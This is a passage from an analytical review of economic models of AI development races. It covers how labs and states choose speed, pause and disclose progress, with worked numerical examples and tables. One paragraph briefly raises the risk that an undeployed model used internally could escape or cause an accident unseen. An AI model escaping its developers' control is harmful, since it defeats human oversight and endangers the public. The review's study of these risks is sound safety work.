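- 0.5% for harm to others, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates
- 7.5% for the contest, because a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize.

If a rule set one pace for all three labs, only the discounting would remain. The takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

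These numbers depend heavily on the inputs, which Gan describes as illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then adjusts the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The 7.5% is therefore what remains after accounting for discounting and harm to others, not a measurement of how much labs want to win.

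If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the required reduction falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the contest accounts for only about 1%. If that chance is below about 12%, discounting and harm to others make labs race at least as hard as Gan assumes, even without a contest. The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed behaviour.

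The contest's importance also depends on how one measures it. In the 75% case, removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12%, while removing only the harm to others lowers it to 33%. In the 25% case, removing the harm to others lowers the chance slightly more than removing the contest does. The contest is therefore the main cause of racing only if the danger is high. The finding that labs race faster than a common rule would allow is more robust, but it still requires that slowing down reduces the danger.

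Sharing research could remove both the contest and the harm to others. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger created by its own research. In Gan's model, the labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. In reality, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

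### When a follower slows down too

In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down, its rivals slow down only partly. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two now have more to lose, so they cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the first lab cuts its research to 10%, the others cut theirs only to 46%. With these inputs, they don't respond to a very small cut.

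In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the follower either matches fully or doesn't match because those are its only options. If the follower in the worked case could take any level of risk, it would take a risk of about 8% when C is 2.08, the value at which it starts to match in the all-or-nothing version. It would choose complete safety only if C were at least 3.87. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), which also models a choice between levels of restriction, finds that developers can be very reckless even if they value winning much less than avoiding destruction.

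The follower's choice depends as much on how likely it thinks a disaster is as on how bad the disaster would be. Suppose the follower in the worked case gains the same speed by racing but disagrees with the 15% risk estimate. If it puts the risk at 5%, it matches the leader only if C is at least 8.2. If it puts the risk at 30%, it matches once C reaches 0.54. A follower that trusts its own safety methods may therefore keep racing even if it agrees with the leader about how bad a failure would be.

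Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, so it is only weak evidence of what a follower elsewhere believes. In their model, the follower is harder to persuade than the leader unless the race is close.

The follower must also believe that waiting makes the technology safer. Gan finds that if labs learned nothing from safety research, a month's delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may delay entry to learn from its rivals' experience. Such a firm might wait longer if the leader also held back, because it would have less to learn from, but it would be waiting for information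 rather than out of shared concern.

Safety progress can also make a follower less cautious. In an example from *Safety Not Guaranteed* with an enmity of 0.3, the follower can hold back if its riskiest option has an 18% chance of causing a disaster. If safety work reduces that chance to 16%, then in the only equilibrium, both states deploy the most powerful systems they can. Gan finds a weaker version of the same effect. If all three labs raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

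This is why Gan expects little effect on speed from the accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

None of this shows how long a follower would keep matching the leader's pause. Roussel and colleagues model a single choice, but they expect that in a longer game a pause would last only until a state had more to gain from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work.

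## A race over time with a shared disaster risk: when a leader's pause ends in joint restraint

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment and immediately see what the other does. Their model can therefore show what a follower does after catching up with a leader that slowed down. Roussel and colleagues' model can't, because its two states each choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh, who open with Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing, study when firms that care only about profit will slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. In one of the outcomes they find, the follower races until it catches up with the leader, and then both hold back permanently.

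### Speeds, danger and profits

Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and the safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, where 0 < g < 1. A racing firm therefore moves faster than safety work, which can catch up if the firm pauses.

Only the frontier creates danger, and only while it is above the threshold. Disaster can then strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Some danger therefore remains during a pause above the threshold, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin*, stopping ends all further risk.

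Until a disaster strikes, a firm earns profits at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A firm's profits grow at rate α if it races while its rival pauses, shrink at rate β if it pauses while its rival races, and grow at rate α − β if both race. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both race. The firms discount future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is that a disaster would end its profits.

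### Catching up as a step towards restraint

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy tells a firm what to do in every position it might be in:

- A follower races until it draws level.
- A leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, but it then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. If the threshold arrives first, the leader advances at speed g, just fast enough to stay on it.
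- Firms that are level and not too far above the threshold pause until it reaches them. From then on, both advance at speed g.

The slowdown therefore succeeds partly because the follower catches up. Catching up undermines the leader's restraint only if the follower keeps racing afterwards. While the follower is behind, moving faster raises its profits without adding danger, because the risk depends only on the frontier.

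The follower's speed also makes the leader more willing to wait. The leader's profits fall while the follower is catching up, and stop falling once they are level. If the follower caught up more slowly, the gap would stay open longer and the leader would have more profit left to lose, perhaps enough to make it race instead.

A leader that starts above the threshold may race a little further before pausing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the follower catches up during this pause, before the threshold reaches their level, and both then wait for it. A leader that speeds up has therefore not necessarily rejected restraint.

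The strategy doesn't always lead to a pause. If the threshold is far below the frontier, the firms race, because waiting for the threshold would sacrifice too much growth and expose them to danger for too long.

### How much danger it takes

Fudenberg and Koh compare the pacing strategy with one in which both firms always race. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which a race from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

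| Effective hazard | Always racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | equilibrium | cannot last |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that two firms each give up by pacing together instead of racing. Each advances more slowly by 1 − g, so its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β), but both avoid the hazard. If the hazard is below the cutoff, racing is worth more than pacing together. A firm level with its rival then won't pace, even if the rival promises to, because by racing it can secure at least the value of a joint race whatever the rival does.

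The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a leader loses if it paces while the follower races. The follower's progress still hurts the leader as much as before, and the leader will pace alone only if the hazard is above this cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, each firm wants to pace if the other will stop at the frontier, but may want to race if the other won't.

Danger that counts as "low" here can be very high by ordinary standards. Suppose a joint race would double both firms' profits every year, safety work advances at half of full speed, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Firms that care only about profit will then pace together only if racing carries a disaster risk of at least 29% a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would be easier to restrain.

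When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. This does not guarantee safety, because a leader already far above the threshold may still race.

### One slowdown with two endings

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. They set the effective hazard between these, at 0.9. The leader starts exactly on the threshold, at 0.2, and the follower at 0.1.

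The leader slows to speed 0.5, staying on the threshold, while the follower races at speed 1. After 0.2 units of time, both firms and the threshold are at 0.3. If both firms follow the pacing strategy, they now advance at 0.5, and there is never any danger. If the follower instead always races, it continues at speed 1 and the leader starts racing again. In this example, the hazard rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, and the chance of disaster within one more unit of time is 80%.

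Measured against its initial profits, the leader's expected payoffs are:

| Leader's choice | Follower's choice once level | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | paces | 0.3699 |
| Races from the start | never draws level | 0.3448 |
| Slows, then races once level | keeps racing | 0.3396 |

The leader gains about 7% by slowing if the follower will stop at the frontier, and loses about 1.5% if it won't. The difference is far larger for everyone else, because one path is safe and the other probably ends in disaster. The leader's payoffs are close together because it discounts the future so heavily that most of the danger comes too late to matter much to it.

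The follower behaves exactly the same way until it catches up, whether or not the slowdown will end in joint restraint. The leader therefore can't predict the outcome from seeing its rival race to catch up, and must decide based on what it expects the follower to do later.

With a lead of 0.1, slowing is the better choice for the leader if it sees at least a 17% chance that the follower will stop. The required confidence rises quickly with the lead, because a leader with a larger lead has more to give up.

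| Lead | Payoff if the follower stops | Payoff if it keeps racing | Chance of stopping needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.335 | none is enough |

With a lead of 0.3, the leader would rather race from the start than wait, even if the follower were certain to stop. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues found that a longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause. In their model, a leader that pauses loses a fixed amount of time, which a long lead can absorb. In this model, pacing lets the follower catch up completely, so a leader with a longer lead loses more. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however far ahead it is.

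Where the firms start also matters. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and two level firms start more than about 0.06 above the threshold, both race forever. Waiting would take only slightly more than 0.12 units of time, but they would be in danger throughout and would give up growth.

The example's numbers have no units, and no choice of units makes all of them realistic. If one unit of time is ten years, the firms discount profits at 30% a year and the leader is a year of full-speed work ahead, but a joint race raises profits by only about 10% a year. If the unit is one year, profits nearly triple each year, which is more realistic for a boom, but the discount rate is 300%. These rates conflict because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms discount the future faster than a joint race makes profits grow. The example shows that both endings are possible, but not how likely either is for real companies.

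### Faster safety work and more patient firms

Faster safety work makes a race less dangerous and therefore more tempting, which is why the labs in Gan's model speed up when safety improves. But it also lets firms that pace themselves advance faster, so they give up less by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, provided that the hazard doesn't rise more and more steeply above the threshold.

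If the hazard in the example were a constant 0.9, racing would be the only possible ending when safety work advanced at less than 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.55, either ending would be possible. Above 0.55, always racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

However, faster safety work can't always rule out racing. When safety work is fast, the frontier barely exceeds the threshold even in a race, so racing creates little danger if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. With the other values in Fudenberg and Koh's example, racing remains an equilibrium at any speed of safety work if the hazard rises by less than 4 for each unit above the threshold. The slope in their example is about 6.4, which is above that cutoff.

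More patient firms are easier to restrain if danger builds up during a race, because they give more weight to the high hazards that come later, which raises the effective hazard. In the example, changing only the discount rate can produce all three outcomes.

| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.26 | always racing is not an equilibrium |
| 3 | 0.90 | racing and pacing are both equilibria |
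| 8 | 0.41 | pacing cannot last |

If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, a firm's patience doesn't affect the cutoffs or the effective hazard. A race is then as dangerous at the start as at any later point, so an impatient firm gives the danger as much weight as a patient one does.

### The threat of a future race

The pacing strategy depends only on the firms' current positions, but firms can also respond to past behavior. For example, both could pace until one of them stops, then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together at every level of capability they will pass through. If either firm would prefer a race at some future level, no strategy can make the pacing permanent.

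The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium at these hazards, meaning that once a race has begun, neither firm gains by slowing alone. But the result applies to firms that start level with each other and at the threshold, so it doesn't explain how a leader and a follower reach that position. To reach it, they need a rule like the pacing strategy, which lets the follower race to catch up without this counting as a breach.

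Gan is more pessimistic, concluding that a voluntary pledge to go slowly wouldn't hold because every lab would gain by speeding up again. Much of the disagreement comes from whether rivals can retaliate against a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do so immediately, but Gan's labs can't, because each chooses a share of computing power for capability research and keeps it for the whole period. Gan acknowledges that the results could change if labs could respond to each other over time.

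A firm that pauses may also get some protection from its rival's self-interest. The rival would lose its own profits in a disaster, so it has a reason to take care even if it has promised nothing. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every equilibrium if safety work advances at more than half of full speed and the discount rate is above α. In the middle range of danger, though, it does not rule out racing, because racing is an equilibrium there.

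Firms that cooperate may not choose the safest form of cooperation. Suppose the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and the hazard plus the discount rate is less than α. Both firms can then earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. But taking turns exposes them to a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

### When progress is hidden

The analysis so far assumes each firm sees the other's true capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed lag. Until it is deployed, a model is invisible to the rival and creates no profit or danger.

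Suppose both firms are pacing and one starts racing in secret. Its rival starts racing only when the first of the faster models comes out. By then the cheat's lead equals that lag multiplied by 1 − g. Since both firms have the same top speed, the rival can't close the gap while the cheat keeps racing. A longer lag therefore means a larger lead and makes cheating more tempting.

In the middle range, pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. With the example's other values and a constant hazard, the longest lag that still sustains pacing is:

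| Hazard | Longest lag | Lead gained by cheating for that long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

A lag of 0.61 is about seven months if a unit of time is a year, and about six years if it is ten years. Visibility matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Below the lower cutoff, even full visibility doesn't help. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm wouldn't want to race ahead even if its rival never found out. A joint race also remains possible at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

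Firms in the middle range can therefore gain by committing to reveal what they have built but not yet deployed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag.

Their assumption that an undeployed model is harmless is doubtful. A developer can use such a model for its own research, and the model could escape or cause an accident before anyone outside knows it exists. Racing in secret would then endanger the firm sooner, which makes cheating less attractive, but it would also endanger a rival that doesn't know it has a reason to react.

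The longest tolerable lag may also shrink as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two countries, during which both keep adding computing power. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. A response time adequate at first could therefore become too long, even if neither country had broken the agreement.

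Catching a cheat sooner requires more monitoring, which a country will pay for only if it costs less than the country gains by cooperating. In Gan's example, the agreement can last for about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These durations depend on assumed values for control and survival, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide those assumptions.

### Where the result could fail

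#### The follower may never draw level

Fudenberg and Koh's follower can advance as fast as the leader, but the follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries when it is six months behind. Those gains run out as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that has stopped. Its own research moves at only about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date.

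A leader that slows to anything above that 13% keeps some of its lead, so it gives up less than Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But the firms then never reach the point at which the follower would stop racing under the pacing strategy.

Gan assumes that a follower can cause a catastrophe even while it is behind the leader, and that it learns to make its systems safe only half as fast. If the first country to finish development also removes the danger from the other, a 24-month joint pause with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the follower keeps going until it finishes too, the chance after the same pause is 79%. Joint restraint therefore achieves much less if the leader's safety methods don't reach the follower.

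#### More than two firms

When there are several followers, one that refuses to stop is enough to push the frontier past the threshold. If each of four followers has an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 41%.

More rivals could also reduce what firms give up by restraining themselves jointly. If each additional rival reduced a firm's profits in the same way as the first, a joint race would bring less growth, because more competitors' progress would offset each firm's own. The lower cutoff would fall, so firms would prefer pacing together at lower levels of danger. However, each firm would still need to trust more rivals to keep to that pace.

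#### Disagreement about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that the leader puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the follower puts it at 0.4, with the cutoffs still at 0.5 and 1. The follower expects to do better by racing than by pacing together, so it won't stop when it catches up. A leader that understands this has no reason to slow down at its estimate of 0.9. It would slow down whatever the follower did only if it put the hazard above 1.

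The speed of safety work is also uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a lab that doesn't know how productive its safety research will be. The lab can promise to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling without knowing how long development will be delayed, or promise a maximum delay without knowing how much risk will remain. Like a lab that commits to a risk ceiling, a leader that waits for safety to catch up can't tell in advance whether the wait will be short enough to be worthwhile, and a follower can't tell how long it will be expected to hold back.

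#### Safety work that firms can pay for

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A real leader that slows down can move people and computing power to safety work, which should make safety advance faster. If the hazard in the example is a constant 0.9, raising the speed of safety work from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

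But if the results protect everyone equally, each firm also has a reason to leave the expense to its rival.

#### A lead that wins for good

Profits in the model change smoothly with capability, and no lead is large enough to end the competition. The threat of a future race deters cheating only because a firm that cheats still faces a rival afterwards. If a firm could use a temporary lead to shut its rival out permanently, retaliation might come too late, and pacing would require a shorter lag than the table above suggests.

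A follower that overtakes a paused leader may still not win. In one of Gan's calculations, the follower secretly starts advancing at the beginning of a three-year pause and passes the leader, which waits until the agreed end. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower gains a decisive advantage only if it can use its temporary lead to do something the leader can't later undo.

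## Models of what rivals know about each other's capabilities

In the pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong's race, developers that know how close they are can take more risk than developers that don't. These results concern different kinds of knowledge, so their implications for visibility don't necessarily conflict.

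### Luck and knowledge of the gap

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend Armstrong's model for the case of two players. Theirs are states trying to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Capability and safety work as they do in Armstrong's race, but luck now plays a part. If one player's capability minus its safety exceeds the other's by d, it wins with probability

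1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how reliably the better performer wins. When d is 0.2, the better performer wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three cases as Armstrong: no information, private information and public information. As in his model, having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness (m). In their main example, where maximum capability (µ) is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is riskier when m is above about 6 and safer when m is lower.

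The case of two players that know they are equally capable shows why. Their equilibrium safety is 2/(me) or 1, whichever is smaller, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, they are completely safe as long as m is no higher than 4, but safety falls to 0.4 when m is 10 and to 0.1 when m is 40. If luck decides most races, a player gains little by dropping a precaution, even against a closely matched rival. Weak players, the main source of danger under private information, change their behavior more slowly as luck becomes more important.

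In a perfectly decisive race, public information is riskier than private information if

µ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e),

provided that µ is at least e + 1. (The published article has a cube in place of the first square, but its own formulas for the players' safety levels give a square.) With an enmity of 0.5, µ has to be above 1.67. With an enmity above about 0.62, any µ of at least e + 1 is enough.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States was working in secret and spending heavily. On this view, publishing capabilities helps early in a race but does harm near the end. However, a race's decisiveness is hard to judge while the race is under way,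 and Emery-Xu and colleagues can only infer it from how confident the participants sounded.

In this model, a race is also more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, whatever the players know. Each player's precautions then slow it down just as much but benefit it less. If winner and loser affect the danger equally and enmity is 0.5, players with no information cut their safety by up to a quarter.

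### A lead of three months instead of twelve

Suppose enmity is 0.5, the race is perfectly decisive, and a developer could save 24 months by dropping every precaution. On the model's scale, a 12-month lead is then 0.5 and a 3-month lead is 0.125. When both developers know the lead, the leader's safety is again the lead divided by enmity, and the follower's safety is half the leader's.

With a known lead of twelve months, the leader is completely safe. Suppose the lead is really three months but the follower still believes it is twelve.

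| Situation | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead is twelve months and both know it | 1 | 0.5 | leader | 0% |
| The lead is three months, but the follower believes it is twelve | 0.625 | 0.5 | leader | 37.5% |
| The follower secretly learns the truth | 0.625 | just under 0.5 | follower | 50% |
| Both know that the lead is three months | 0.25 | 0.125 | leader | 75% |

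In the second row, the leader knows about the follower's mistake and takes as much care as it can while staying ahead. If the follower discovers its mistake, perhaps through a leak, it needs to cut safety only very slightly to win. Most of the added danger comes when the leader realizes that the follower knows. The leader then has to protect a small lead against a rival that will take much greater risks to overtake it.

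When luck matters more, the same news can make the race safer. Let m be 4, so that with equal precautions a three-month lead wins 62% of the time and a twelve-month lead 88%. The leader is now completely safe at either lead. The follower's safety is 0.82 if both developers know it is twelve months behind, and 0.94 if both know it is three months behind. A closer follower is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from its own carelessness. The chance of disaster is 3.9% with a twelve-month lead and 2.5% with a three-month lead.

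### Announcing a lead to discourage a rival

A leader might publicize its progress, hoping that followers will give up. Economists have studied this tactic in patent races, where the first firm to finish gets the patent. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) finds that a firm has a reason to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't revealed one and research is costly. According to Kocourek's (2020) slides on the same work, the news discourages a rival that has made no breakthrough but speeds up one that has.

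Two later papers, both summarized in Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, examine when discouraging a rival works. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress makes a rival less willing to continue its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Strategic disclosure in R&D races*, study milestones that show both that the goal is achievable, which encourages the rival, and that the lead has grown, which discourages it. Firms announce their milestones when the discouraging effect is stronger.

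Whether a follower speeds up depends on how much doing so would improve its chance of winning. Suppose that winning adds 100 to the follower's payoff and sprinting subtracts 20. If the lead is three months, a sprint might raise the follower's chance of winning from 20% to 50%, which is worth 30, so it sprints. If the lead is twelve months, a sprint might raise that chance only from 1% to 5%, which is worth 4, so it doesn't. Ding similarly distinguishes between contestable leads, where news of the leader's progress makes speeding up more valuable to a rival, and insurmountable leads, where such news makes it less valuable.

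This argument depends on the sprint being expensive. If it cost less than 4, the follower would sprint even when it was twelve months behind. This helps explain why the follower in Roussel and colleagues' model never gives up, since racing there carries a risk of disaster but no expense. Training frontier models is expensive, so AI developers can be discouraged from racing. The effect is probably weaker than in a patent race, though, because a developer can still sell a model that isn't the best.

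A leader that slows down also gives rivals more reason to try to catch up, because a lead they could not close while it was racing can become closable during a long pause. To keep discouraging them, the leader would have to convince them that its lead is long and that its pause will be much shorter than that lead.

Unproven claims about capabilities can provoke a rival. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles to persuade the United States that it was far behind. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. It had 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. But if American leaders thought they could catch up, proof could have made them build even faster.

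In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs that would speed up the final innovation.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine knowledge of what a rival is doing. In their model, two firms start at the same point and advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

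If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the disaster rate has risen to match the rate at which a firm's own progress increases its profits. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too.

Delay weakens this reasoning. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped loses profits to it and remains exposed to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which profits grow at rate α with a firm's own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, the discount rate is r, and disasters strike at a constant rate λ, which is above α. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

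(λ − α + β)/(rα).

With λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, this is 15 units of time. Firms can tolerate such a long delay because racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in each unit of time, so even a small chance that the rival will notice before a disaster makes stopping worthwhile. As in the pacing model, firms tolerate longer delays when the danger is greater.

With a shorter delay, firms in this example always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. They may therefore go past the point where they would have stopped if news were instant. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot is small, and its upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

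Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm is either rational or a type that races whatever happens. Rational firms can agree to stop together at a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But stopping together becomes harder to sustain, because a firm loses little by continuing for a while to check that its rival has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

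With the same numbers as before, suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | both race forever |
| Less than 0.56 | one can stop first and a rational rival will follow |

Cutting the delay from 3 to 1 would therefore make the outcome worse, and only a further cut to below 0.56 would help. Even then, two rational firms might both keep racing, though the chance of this is at most 30% if news is instant. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational above about 12%, endless racing is never the only possible outcome, however long the delay. These levels of trust are low because disaster is certain if the race never ends, so firms in a milder race could need much more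 trust.

The result applies less directly to a temporary slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart, threats to resume could either prolong the race past the original stopping point or support an earlier stop.

### The gap, the speed and the danger

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each player chooses only once, so knowing the capability gap can change how much risk a player takes but can't help it respond to a rival that breaks a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Both results can therefore hold in the same industry. Publishing the size of a narrow lead can make developers race more recklessly, and hiding whether a rival has resumed work can make an agreement collapse.

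A follower deciding how to respond to a slowdown needs to know how far ahead the leader is and how fast it is moving, which together determine how soon the follower can catch up. Learning that the leader has paused therefore gives the follower much more reason to pursue if it also knows that the lead is short. The leader needs to know whether the follower will keep racing after catching up.

Knowledge of the danger affects whether either side wants to hold back at all, and worse news doesn't always produce more caution. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that the danger persists after firms stop and depends on how far the frontier has advanced. A firm then stops when the rate at which progress raises its profits is no higher than

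(increase in the hazard from further progress)/(discount rate + existing hazard).

Suppose progress raises profits at a rate of 0.3 and the hazard by 0.1, and the discount rate is 0.1. The firm stops if the added hazard, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard, exceeds 0.3. If the existing hazard is 0.1, this ratio is 0.5, so the firm stops. If the existing hazard is 0.4, the ratio is 0.2 and the firm continues, because it already expects to lose most of its future profits. So evidence that the next step is dangerous can restrain a follower, while evidence that existing systems are dangerous can make it less careful. A warning can also reveal that the leader has made progress, which may encourage the follower to pursue it.

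An outside evaluator could confirm that a developer has paused without publishing how capable its unreleased models are. But it couldn't keep the gap between developers secret the whole time. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a follower stops racing once it catches up, so someone has to tell it when it has. Rivals can also test the models a developer releases, so the evaluator could hide only the part of the lead that comes from unreleased models.

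## What a rival can infer from an unexplained slowdown

A leader may slow down without giving a reason, or give one that its followers don't believe. They then have to judge from the slowdown itself, which may be no more than a model that comes out months late. Economists call this a signal, meaning an action from which others infer something that only the actor knows. A follower has to weigh at least six explanations:

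- The leader has found a danger in its systems, which the follower may soon meet too.
- It has made a breakthrough and is keeping it quiet, so its lead is longer than it looks.
- A training run has failed. The follower can catch up, unless it runs into the same obstacle.
- It is short of computing power or money, which also lets the follower catch up.
- A government has pressed it to slow down, and may press the follower next.
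- It wants to influence regulation or improve its reputation, and may not have slowed much at all.

Of these explanations for the leader's slowdown, only a safety concern clearly gives the follower a reason to be more careful. A failed training run or a shortage is a reason to speed up.

### A worked example

Suppose a follower starts with the probabilities in the first column of numbers below. Danger and progress are linked because more advanced projects turn up dangerous abilities more often. The numbers for this link come from an example by Ding, in which a leader that has found a serious danger has also made a major advance 70% of the time, compared with 10% for a leader that hasn't. The other numbers are only illustrative, and for simplicity no two of the other causes occur together.

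| What is happening at the leader | Chance beforehand | Chance that it leads to a visible slowdown | Chance after a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger found, with a major advance | 14% | 50% | 35% |
| Danger found, without one | 6% | 50% | 15% |
| Major advance, no danger found | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| Failed training run | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Shortage of computing power or money | 10% | 20% | 10% |
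| Government pressure | 4% | 50% | 10% |
| Campaign to shape regulation or reputation | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| None of these | 40% | 0.5% | 1% |

Multiplying the first two numbers in each row gives the chance that the cause and a slowdown both occur. These products add up to 20%, the overall chance of a slowdown. The first row contributes 7 of those 20 percentage points, or 35% of the total.

After seeing the slowdown, a rival would put the chance that the leader has found a danger at 50%, up from 20%, and the chance that it has made a major advance at 45%, up from 22%. Even if an unannounced breakthrough never caused a slowdown by itself, the chance of an advance would still rise to 39%, because danger and progress tend to occur together. The rival therefore has more reason to fear both the technology and being left behind.

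### What an explanation adds

The leader can try to separate the two by explaining itself. Each row below the second adds one piece of evidence to the slowdown.

| What the follower learns | Chance of danger | Chance of a major advance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 22% |
| The leader has slowed down | 50% | 45% |
| The leader says that it did so for safety | 60% | 50% |
| The leader accepts a heavy cost | 89% | 64% |
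| An evaluator confirms the danger | 100% | 70% |
| An evaluator confirms the danger and traces it to a model already on sale | 100% | 28% |

The statement is weak evidence of danger because 90% of leaders that have found a danger would make it, but so would 60% of those that haven't. Accepting the cost is stronger evidence because 40% of leaders that have found a danger would do so, compared with 5% of those that haven't. The last row assumes that the danger lies in a model already on sale for 10% of leaders with a major advance and 60% of those without one.

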